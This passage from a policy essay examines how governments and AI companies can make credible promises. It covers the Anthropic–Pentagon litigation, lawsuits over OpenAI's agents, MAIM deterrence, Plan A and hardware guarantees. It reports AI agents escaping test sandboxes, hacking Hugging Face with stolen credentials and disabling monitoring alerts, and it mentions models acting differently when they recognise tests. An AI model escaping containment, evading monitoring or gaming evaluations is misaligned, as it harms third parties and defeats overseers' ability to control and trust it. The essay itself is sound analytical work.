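| What it reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the designation under a 2010 procurement provision | The designation under a 2018 supply chain law |
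| First ruling | Blocked all three on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on nearly all claims, 27 August | For the government by two votes to one, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were very close to a deal. Lin also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut off a model once the department had it, and that the department tested each new model. Before she ruled, the government had shifted its argument from sabotage during an operation to the risk of a "poisoned" update.

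Lin did not require the department to keep buying Claude. She objected to the other penalties, which she thought the government would not have imposed if Anthropic had refused quietly.

The appeals court majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority also thought the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept certain terms, not from anything the company said, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words suggest that Congress had other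 threats in mind.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree. Unless the full court reverses the panel, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider boycott, but a higher court could still overturn it.

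### Was it retaliation?

The two courts disagreed about whether speech or refusal caused the designation. A promise not to retaliate would cover both. If the appeals court is right, the government may lawfully do serious harm to a company for refusing terms, as long as officials can link the refusal to a security risk.

Declining to buy a product on the seller's terms is not retaliation, and Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier. But the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, the order to civilian agencies and the threat of prosecution all went much further.

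The best test is how the government would have treated an ally for doing the same thing. The government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect, yet it designated only Anthropic as a risk. Hegseth could answer that no other supplier had raised these objections, so there was no ally to compare with Anthropic. His threat to use the Defense Production Act is harder to explain, because it would have forced a supposed saboteur's model into military systems.

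### What refusing costs

Much of the designation's harm to Anthropic came from customers' reactions. Before Lin's first ruling, more than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

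After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that disagrees with the government could still do this because it fears being the next target. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

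An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect another company's choice. Suppose accepting the government's terms would do the company 3 units of harm, because staff would resign and some customers would object. Refusing would do 1 unit of harm if the company only lost the contract, and 10 if it faced a full boycott. It will refuse only if it puts the chance of a boycott below about 22%. If it expects courts to block most of the boycott, reducing the harm from 10 to 4, it will refuse at any chance below about 67%. Independent courts can therefore provide some of the protection that a promise would, and each ruling in the Anthropic case changes how much protection other companies can expect.

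The dispute also gave companies reasons to be less afraid. Anthropic survived, and within weeks White House officials were discussing its new Mythos model with Amodei. A company whose product the government badly wants may have more protection than any promise could give. This is worrying because it encourages companies to make themselves indispensable, and because a less useful company that refused the government might suffer more.

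It was also unclear who in the government could have promised Anthropic anything. In September a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A company that settles with one department may still be penalized by another, even under the same president.

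### Cases that look more like accountability

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a break-in that its AI agents carried out in July. The agents escaped from an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly built advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

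Bonta's action against OpenAI looks much more like accountability than the Anthropic designation does. He is relying on state laws that apply to everyone, an independent court will decide before OpenAI pays anything, and another company was the victim of the break-in. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had refused him something he wanted.

OpenAI replies that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Anthropic and Google have disclosed break-ins by their own models. The scale of the attack on Hugging Face might justify the different treatment, since METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August that about 700 agents had joined it. But "public nuisance", one of Bonta's legal grounds, is broad enough to give a prosecutor a lot of choice about whom to sue. OpenAI's complaint would look stronger if Anthropic or Google had a comparable incident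 and California did nothing.

The suit may also discourage openness. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company that reads the complaint may investigate or publish less, like the executive who fears a trial over a test result. California could reduce this risk without dropping the case, for example by seeking smaller penalties for problems that a company reported promptly.

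Other states have sued OpenAI over different harms. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued in October, following Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Florida's attorney general is a Republican and California's is a Democrat, so partisan revenge is a poor explanation for the suits as a whole. A president's promise not to punish a company would not rule out such suits, because it does not bind the states.

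The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission would be enforcing the EU's AI Act, which lets it fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers such tests.

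Investigating two competitors for the same kind of conduct under an existing law is a good sign of accountability. The companies might still suspect Europe of targeting American firms. A useful comparison would be how the Commission responds if agents built by Mistral, a French developer, escape in the same way.

### The new Congress and campaign money

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. WilmerHale, a law firm, expects AI to be at the top of the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Congress can do less to a company than the Pentagon did to Anthropic, because new laws need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. But it can make executives hand over documents and answer questions under oath, and state prosecutors can read the documents and testimony.

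Some of the companies had tried to influence the election. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours safety rules. After the election, the publication Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favouring safety rules had done well.

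Campaign spending makes retaliation harder to distinguish from accountability. A committee chair may have good reasons to question a company that spent millions trying to defeat her, but the company will suspect revenge. Amodei told his staff in February that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. If executives believe election winners punish those who backed the losers, they have a reason to spend more on the next election, which makes them look even more like political opponents.

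The new majority could weaken this suspicion by announcing neutral criteria before issuing any subpoenas. For example, it could call every developer that trains models above a certain size and ask each the same questions. It could also question Pentagon officials about Anthropic, since an inquiry into possible retaliation would help reassure companies that refuse a government demand.

Congress can already offer witnesses a limited promise. With a two-thirds vote, a committee can ask a court to order testimony that state and federal prosecutors cannot use against the witness, either directly or as a lead to other evidence. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified under such an order in 1987, and an appeals court later threw out his convictions because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. An AI executive could therefore tell Congress about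 a hidden test result without prosecutors being able to use that testimony against him. But they could still charge him using independent evidence, and companies cannot get this protection.

### Trading protection for openness

Legislators have proposed narrower bargains with AI developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil lawsuits over mistakes their products make when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use them at work. In return, developers would have to publish a description of each model's tests and known weaknesses, and the instructions that shape its behaviour. They could withhold trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or finding a serious new fault. The bill would not protect developers from lawsuits over reckless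 or deliberate misconduct.

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project advised on the bill and tentatively endorsed it, but he pointed out that a company could accept the liability and keep its secrets. Companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to do this, just as many South African officers who did not expect a trial ignored the offer of amnesty.

Congress has not passed the RISE Act, which lapses when the current Congress ends in January. Lummis, who did not seek re-election, leaves the Senate at the same time. A similar California bill, SB 813, would have given developers certified by an approved private body a defence against some injury claims, but it did not pass in 2025. Neither bill offered executives protection from prison.

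A later Congress could undo such a law, and its treatment of other industries shows several ways this might go:

- *It could take protection away for past conduct.* Websites had been immune since 1996 from most lawsuits over what their users posted. In 2018 Congress removed this immunity for some sex-trafficking claims, including claims about things that had already happened.
- *It could let protection expire.* A 2015 law shielded companies that shared information about cyberattacks, and it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. The law did, however, say that information companies had already shared would stay protected.
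- *It could leave protection alone.* A 2005 law shields gun makers from many lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Democrats have opposed it for years, but it survived two periods when they held the presidency and both houses.

The 2015 law is the best template for an AI bill because it removes the worst danger for a company that discloses information. Congress can still withdraw the protection after a developer has published its model's weaknesses and can no longer take the information back. A clause that keeps past disclosures protected would at least give the developer the protection it was promised for disclosing.

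The RISE Act would also have had an advantage over a promise to a retiring executive, because the exchange would have repeated. If Congress had broken its side of the bargain, developers could have stopped publishing information about their next models. An executive who has handed over his only powerful system has nothing comparable to withhold if the promise to him is broken.

### What a leading company could promise

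Companies may also need to reassure governments and competitors. A government that fears what a company will do with a large lead might move against it, and a competitor with the same fear might take reckless risks to catch up. The sources on AI almost never discuss such reassurance as a promise of non-retaliation, so most of what follows is inference.

A government would first want to know that the company would not cut it off or sabotage it. The Anthropic dispute suggests how to make part of that promise believable. Anthropic could not switch off a model already running on the department's systems, so officials did not have to trust the company about that model. Its promise about the next model was harder to believe. Testing can reduce this doubt only if testers can find behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden, and only to the extent that they can.

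Competitors would want a promise that the leader will not use its AI to destroy them. OpenAI came close to offering something even more generous in its 2018 charter. It said it would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, cared about safety, and was close to building AGI first. But OpenAI would decide whether a competitor qualified, and no outsider could enforce the promise.

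OpenAI's profit cap shows how a company can give up a commitment without openly breaking it. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it restructured and removed the cap. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, used their power over the restructuring to obtain safety commitments, but did not make OpenAI keep the cap.

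| Promise by the leading company | Who could enforce it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Not to cut off a government's current model | The government, by running its own copy | The copy becomes obsolete |
| Not to sabotage the next model | Government testers | They miss a hidden behaviour |
| To stop competing and help a safer project | Nobody outside the company | The company decides that no competitor qualifies |
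| To sell competitors access to its AI on equal terms | A court, under a settlement | The company secretly gives them a weaker version |

Companies may break antitrust law if they agree not to compete hard against one another. A settlement with the government avoids this problem and lets a judge enforce the terms. In 1956 the telephone monopoly AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents, mostly without charge, and to stay out of most other industries. The restrictions lasted until the 1980s, and many companies used the patents, including those on the transistor. California's suit against OpenAI could end in a similar settlement, with a court enforcing safety measures that the company now only promises.

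A court can enforce a company's promise only while the company has more to lose from disobeying than it could gain. AT&T needed the government's permission to run its telephone business and could not have replaced the officials who supervised it. If a company with superintelligent AI expected to gain control of the state, even a fine equal to everything it owned might not deter it. A government that wants an enforceable promise from the leading AI company would need to get it before the company's lead became that large.

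## A leading state's promise to spare its rivals

A promise between states raises the same problem as a promise to an executive, and no court can enforce it. If China did not believe an American promise never to subjugate it with superintelligent AI, it might attack while it still had a chance. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest look for ways to make the promise believable.

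Patell and Guest have a narrow promise in mind. The United States would promise not to "trample" its adversaries, meaning not to threaten their survival as states, but it could still outgrow and out-invent them. They argue that this would serve America's own interests, because a war with a near-equal would do it extreme harm even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

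The government would make the promise, although companies build the AI. Foreign officials may not see much difference between the two. Patell and Guest cite a study of Chinese military researchers, who treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. A promise that left out private companies would therefore probably not reassure anyone in Beijing.

### Why good intentions today are not enough

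Two obstacles make the promise hard to believe. The first is the power shift in Powell's model of war. The way the United States behaves while other countries can hurt it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they could not. The second is that a financial penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

Patell and Guest call the other obstacle "type shift." Game theorists use "type" for a player's characteristics that others cannot observe. Here it means how much the United States would want to dominate its rivals if it could. Most models assume a player's type stays fixed, but voters replace presidents, and a president's aims may change as domination becomes possible. No official has ever held that much power, so a rival has no record to judge by and may assume the worst.

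### Four ways to signal restraint

A costly signal is an action that carries information because it requires a sacrifice, or that changes what the sender will want to do later. Patell and Guest adapt one of Fearon's models to compare four kinds of costly signal. In their model, a leading state signals restraint, and its rival then either starts a preventive war or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it.

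Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side would lose 50 in a preventive war and that the rival would lose 1,000 if the leader dominated it. An aggressive leader would gain 100 from dominating the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival cannot tell which kind of leader it faces.

| Signal | When the leader pays | What would stop an aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A penalty of at least 100 |
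| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | No amount that a restrained leader would pay |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | No amount that a restrained leader would pay |
| Reducible costs | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | A deposit of at least 100 |

*Tying hands.* A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. In the model, even an aggressive leader keeps the promise if the damage is worth at least 100. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country gained from it, and a dominant state would have little need for foreign governments' trust. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise would still do some damage, since it might be better to be a rich and admired country than a hated one, but they doubt it would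 be enough.

Mobilising troops is a sunk cost. A state spends the money even if the troops never fight, so mobilising shows that it cares about a dispute. A state trying to show restraint could similarly spend heavily on research into making military AI follow rules, but an aggressive leader has more to gain from looking harmless. A restrained leader would spend up to 50 to avoid a war that would cost it 50. An aggressive leader would spend up to 150, because it would avoid the same war and could then dominate its rival. Spending therefore can't set the restrained leader apart, because any sum high enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one.

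A country that builds a base on an ally's territory takes on *installment costs*, because it commits itself to years of upkeep. A leading state might signal restraint in the same way by permanently funding the same research. But an aggressive state would fund it too, for the same reason, and still dominate its rival when it was ready.

*Reducible costs.* The standard example is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but saves lives if war comes, so building one suggests that a state is willing to fight. Patell and Guest reverse the idea with a deposit that the leading state would get back only if it kept the peace. This would not rely on voters or foreign governments getting angry over a broken promise, but the deposit would have to be worth at least as much to the leader as domination.

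A rival can't easily tell from any of these signals which kind of leader is sending it. A signal would reveal this only if an aggressive leader refused to send it, and such a leader normally has every reason to pretend. In the model, tied hands or a deposit can separate the two kinds of leader if two conditions hold. The penalty must be at least 150, so that an aggressive leader would rather fight now than make the promise and break it. The aggressive leader must also expect to lose at least 50 by keeping the promise, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up. Leaders that would rather fight now than leave an advantage unused later are probably rare. A rival would therefore usually have to rely on the penalty being large enough to deter the leader from breaking its promise, without learning what the leader wanted.

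A restrained leading state might also turn aggressive later, which is called type shift. The rival waits only if the probability of this is no more than its loss from war divided by its loss from domination. With losses of 50 from war and 1,000 from domination, the limit is 5%. If each change of president carried a 3% chance of a turn to aggression, two changes would bring the total to about 6%, above the limit.

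Patell and Guest present changes of president as a threat to tied hands as well, but their own model suggests that these changes matter mainly when the penalty for breaking the promise is too small. A penalty that outweighs the gains from domination would restrain a leader that turned aggressive just as it would restrain one that had always been aggressive. Changes of president are most dangerous to a promise that depends on the character of the people in office.

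### What the United States could do now

No measure available today would impose a penalty close to that size, so Patell and Guest propose combining many weak ones. They also suggest foreclosure guarantees, such as AI systems that would refuse to help trample anyone, but these would need technology that does not yet work reliably. Their other proposals are ordinary political measures.

Diplomacy is the easiest place to start and the least convincing, since a state can give private assurances it doesn't mean. Regular talks would still let American officials find out whether anyone believed them and whether a rival was considering an attack. Each new administration could also use the talks to renew the promise, which might reduce the worry about type shift. The president could also appoint people whose careers show respect for other countries' sovereignty. This would matter most for the posts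 that oversee Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's most secret weapons projects, which would probably include any new weapons designed by AI.

The government could publish rules for its own use of AI, restrict access to any model whose safeguards it had removed, and have auditors check each removal. Congress could also learn more about secret weapons. The defence secretary can waive normal reporting on a Special Access Program, so that only a few committee leaders and staff hear about it. Patell and Guest suggest banning such waivers for weapons derived from AI.

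They focus mostly on war powers, because a president who needed the consent of Congress could not launch a surprise attack alone. But existing law has gaps. Government lawyers argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities" and that strikes on Syria in 2018 were not war in the constitutional sense. Exceptions to the notice rules for covert action could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

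Reforms could easily fail to cover the kind of attack that a rival would fear most. A 2014 Senate bill would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack with AI-controlled weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours. The reforms would also work only if Congress could still restrain a president who controlled superintelligent AI, and *The Manhattan Trap* gives reasons to doubt that it could.

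Such measures could frighten the people they were meant to calm. If the Pentagon suddenly rewrote its rules for AI-derived weapons, Chinese analysts might conclude that it would soon have them. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because the new rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

### A deposit held abroad

Escrow would put the idea of a refundable deposit into practice. A third party would hold something valuable that belonged to the United States and would keep or destroy it if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest describe this as speculative and far outside what American policymakers would now consider. They see three difficulties:

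- *When to return the deposit.* If the third party returned it on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait for that date and attack the next day. A long delay would still give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.
- *How much to ask for.* A deposit worth a tenth of a country's annual output today would be worth a hundredth if AI made its economy ten times larger. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts.
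- *Theft.* A state strong enough to trample its rivals might also be strong enough to take its deposit back. The holder could destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack, so the state would have to strike both targets at once.

Using AI chips as the deposit could solve the first difficulty. The United States could keep many chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so it would never need them back. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The host would have to be brave, since it would be punishing the world's most powerful country after that country had shown it was willing to attack.

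Chips are also more useful as a penalty than money or paintings, because if the leader's power depended on computing capacity, losing them might weaken its attack as well as make it more expensive. This would work only if enough of its capacity were abroad, and only until it had trained weapons or smaller models that didn't need that capacity.

### Why doubt makes the promise easier

In the scenario so far, the rival knows that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Real governments would be much less certain. They might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would get it, or that it would last.

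There are good reasons to doubt that a leading state could dominate a nuclear power, since it would have to make sure that few or none of its enemy's warheads could reach their targets. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* from IAPS, where Guest works, even an early superintelligence might find it very difficult to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened. Fearon goes further in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability.

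Doubt about whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage can make a rival much more willing to wait. In the example, a rival that was sure of a US advantage would wait only if it put the chance of being trampled at 5% or less. Now suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if so, a 40% chance that the United States will get it. The overall chance is 20%, so the rival would wait even if it thought a dominant United States had a 25% chance of trampling it. If nuclear retaliation raised the loss from a preventive war from 50 to 300, the rival would wait even if it were sure that a dominant United States would trample it.

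A promise of restraint may therefore need to remove only some of a rival's suspicion. Patell and Guest add that the promise need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up. They regard doubt about an American advantage as the realistic case, but that doubt could disappear quickly if a new model did something generals had thought impossible. In the example, if the estimated chance of an American advantage rose from 20% to 40%, the level of suspicion the rival could tolerate would fall from 25% to 12.5%. The United States would do better to start building its credibility before such a surprise than after it.

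### Threats to disable a rival's AI

Some strategists think that states should not rely on such promises. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed an alternative in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that sought dominance through superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with missiles.

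Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend AI deterrence against its critics. They write that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them", and that American assurances would not comfort Russia. They think sabotage is feasible because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that give off too much heat to hide underground, on fragile supply chains, and on companies with lax security. They also regard sabotage as self-defence, since the state seeking total dominance upset the balance.

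Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. A state that tried it would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. They also hope that rivals who can damage each other's projects will see the value of inspections, and that threats will eventually lead to agreements that states can verify.

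Their brief case against promises is that Russia would not be reassured. Patell and Guest point out that this leaves out what the United States might do to become more believable. Russia also would not need to trust the United States completely. It would only need to think that attacking was worse than waiting.

Deterrence by sabotage also depends on a promise not to sabotage a state that holds back, just as the threat of prison depends on a promise not to jail people who obey the law. If China thought the United States would sabotage its AI industry in any case, it might as well race.

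MAIM needs a promise that may be easier to keep. A state would promise not to attack AI projects that stay below an agreed limit, and would make this promise while its rival could still hit back. But states have to be able to tell when a project crosses the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with some ambiguity, and that no rival has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response. But a government might not notice that a rival had started to automate its research, as it would notice a failure of its power grid.

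### If change comes in small steps

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, thinks MAIM is designed for the wrong danger. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he predicts that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and arrive at different times in different fields. A state might be far ahead in hacking but not in biology, and it would still need years to test discoveries and manufacture weapons. On this view, no state would suddenly gain the power to dominate the rest.

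If Mazarr is right, reassurance is more workable, because deals in Powell's model break down when power shifts quickly. If the shift takes ten years, the two sides can adjust their bargain along the way, and each can see whether the other is keeping its word before risking more.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, so he would add good intelligence about the other side's progress, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection for data centres and essential services. He thinks neither country could disable hundreds of AI facilities in the other without using nuclear weapons, and that watching for the moment to strike would make both sides quick to attack. He argues that Cold War deterrence was stable because neither side could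 gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on states being ready to do so.

The main disagreement is over whether change will be gradual. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could take one country from a narrow lead to superintelligence in months to years. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Even if that happens, Mazarr could be right that factories and laboratories would delay the military effects. But a rival might not wait to find out, and Mazarr accepts that states could act rashly if they merely believed a sudden shift was coming.

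### Plan A and computing power that rivals can destroy

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not forecast, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under "Plan A", as the project calls it, the United States and China agree to ban rapid, automated AI research, publish what happens in their research data centres, and allow other companies and countries to catch up. Patell and Guest ask how a state with a decisive advantage could reassure others, whereas Plan A is meant to address the same fear by stopping any state from getting one.

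A slowdown creates a danger of its own if countries keep building data centres in the meantime. As Kokotajlo explained to 80,000 Hours, a state that was a year away from superintelligence when it signed the deal might be a month away if the deal collapsed four years later, because it would have so many more chips. Plan A therefore makes the new chips easy to destroy, in two ways:

- Chips in one country would stop working unless the other country kept sending them a code.
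- The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither could defend them for long. If the rival's troops approached, the operators would wreck the chips to keep them out of enemy hands.

Each side would also keep a smaller, protected reserve of chips in proportion to what it had before the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives the shares that the AI Futures Project expects in 2040:

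| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in use under the deal | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Protected reserve, if the deal fails | 80% | 8% | 12% |

This arrangement needs much less trust than a promise of restraint. While the deal lasts, China can see what American researchers are doing and use their methods, so it has less reason to fear a sudden American lead. If the deal fails, neither side keeps the extra computing power it built during the slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the aim as a "trustless" deal, one that neither side could break even if it wanted to. In the earlier example, Plan A lowers the chance that anyone gains a decisive advantage, while a promise of restraint makes the winner less likely to misuse it.

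The two sides would still have to trust each other not to misuse the power to destroy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, suggests that China might deliberately cripple both countries' computing power if its own economy were less dependent on computing, or that an unstable president might do so over an unrelated quarrel. Kokotajlo answers that whoever started the destruction would suffer heavily, since the other side would respond in kind, so each side could credibly promise not to do it over a trade dispute.

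The same losses make it hard to believe that anyone would carry out the threat. Forethought points out that fear of retaliation stops a nuclear power from attacking, but under Plan A it would stop a state from punishing a cheat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its own and race. Destroying the American data centres would also cut China's computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth. To prevent a quick recovery, both sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well, which by the late 2030s could mean most of the physical economy.

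If nobody carried out the threat, the slowdown could leave the world worse off. Forethought calculates from the project's figures that the extra chips would make an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI research, about 25 times faster in 2033 and 600 times faster in 2040, when a process that would have taken a year could take less than a day. Plan A is also much harder to reverse for knowledge than for chips, because nobody can destroy the research methods China would have learned during the deal.

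Kokotajlo agrees that a state might lose its nerve, but only if it thought the danger was modest. He argues that a country that expected to be conquered would still destroy the chips. This is plausible if the government has weeks to think and can see clearly what its rival is doing, but less so if the whole process takes days and officials disagree about what they are seeing.

*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Getting the deal signed may be even harder. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China would be attracted by access to American research, the thing Washington would be most likely to refuse. If the deal preserved the American lead instead, Beijing would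 see it as containment.

The United States could promise restraint without giving up its lead. But the promise would leave China dependent on American goodwill, which Plan A is meant to avoid. The promise could still support Plan A, since a government that expected decent treatment if the deal collapsed would have less reason to race at the first sign of cheating.

Forethought would reduce the danger by limiting new data centres and allowing slow progress in software, a variant that Kokotajlo considers reasonable. It also suggests that, if countries do build the chips, they could make the threat believable by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. This would prevent leaders from backing down, but it would also prevent anyone from stopping the bombing after a false alarm.

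## AI systems and hardware as enforcers

A government that controlled superintelligent AI could break its promises because nobody would be strong enough to punish it. AI systems, or the chips they run on, might enforce those promises by making them very difficult or impossible to break. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this a foreclosure guarantee. Unlike a costly signal, which makes a leader lose something by breaking a promise, a foreclosure guarantee would hold back even a leader willing to accept that loss.

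Patell and Guest describe two ways a state could limit its AI. It could build AI without the dangerous capability, such as AI that cannot design a weapon able to disarm a rival. The state would have to remove such abilities deliberately, because they tend to appear as AI gets better at everything else. It could instead build AI that has the ability but refuses to use it, even if a president orders it to. Nearly all of this work concerns promises between states, so applying it to former officials and defeated companies is an inference.

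### Ways to bind an AI system

A model specification is a document that describes how a developer wants its AI to behave. American developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to theirs, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter and in its 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. But training only makes an AI more likely to follow its specification, and anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply stop it from refusing requests. So without much better technology, such an addition would be a signal of American intentions, not a guarantee.

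*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that obey their government except when an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that its task might breach and compare plausible readings of them. If the text was unclear, it could consult the rulings of an arbitral body attached to the treaty. The agent would refuse if the chance of a breach was higher than the legal risk the treaty allowed.

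Maas and Olasunkanmi think states might agree to ban AI agents from supporting coup attempts. An AI that is loyal to its leaders but ignores the law would not fear a trial or object morally to a coup, and it would be less likely than a human official to leak to the press. They cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the proposal for assuming that an AI can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that an AI's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis questioned AI models about customary international law, the models described the correct method but had instead run a general literature search that included reports by non-profits. An AI that tends to please its users might also choose a strained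 reading of the treaty that suits its own government.

States might not need to know how an AI reasons if they could test it until they all accepted its answers. Testing would be enough only if the AI behaved the same way afterwards, and some models already change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

Limits built into chips would depend less on an AI's judgment. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that would sit beside the AI chip and check what it was doing, and a secure enclosure that would protect both from tampering. Some versions would only report on the chip's activity. A state could use them to prove that a data centre had not trained a forbidden model, without revealing what it had done there, but the state could also hide some chips and leave them out of its reports. Other versions would block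 forbidden work, even after the chips were smuggled abroad, and could also stop a model from moving to unguarded chips.

Such chips can enforce only rules they can check. Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip would have difficulty detecting whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. A limit on computing power is easier to check, but researchers can learn to do more with the same amount. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* lists as a limitation that such chips could govern only the frontier of AI. If the computing power needed to train a given model keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10,000 guarded chips today would take about 300 ordinary ones in 40 months.

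Mathematical proof can make some promises more reliable. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that an operation respects agreed constraints before it can carry out the operation, so nobody has to trust the agent. This could protect a retired executive's pension through a rule such as "do not release these funds without both signatures". But the proof covers only cases that the system's model of the world allows, and nobody has turned "do not persecute him" into a precise constraint.

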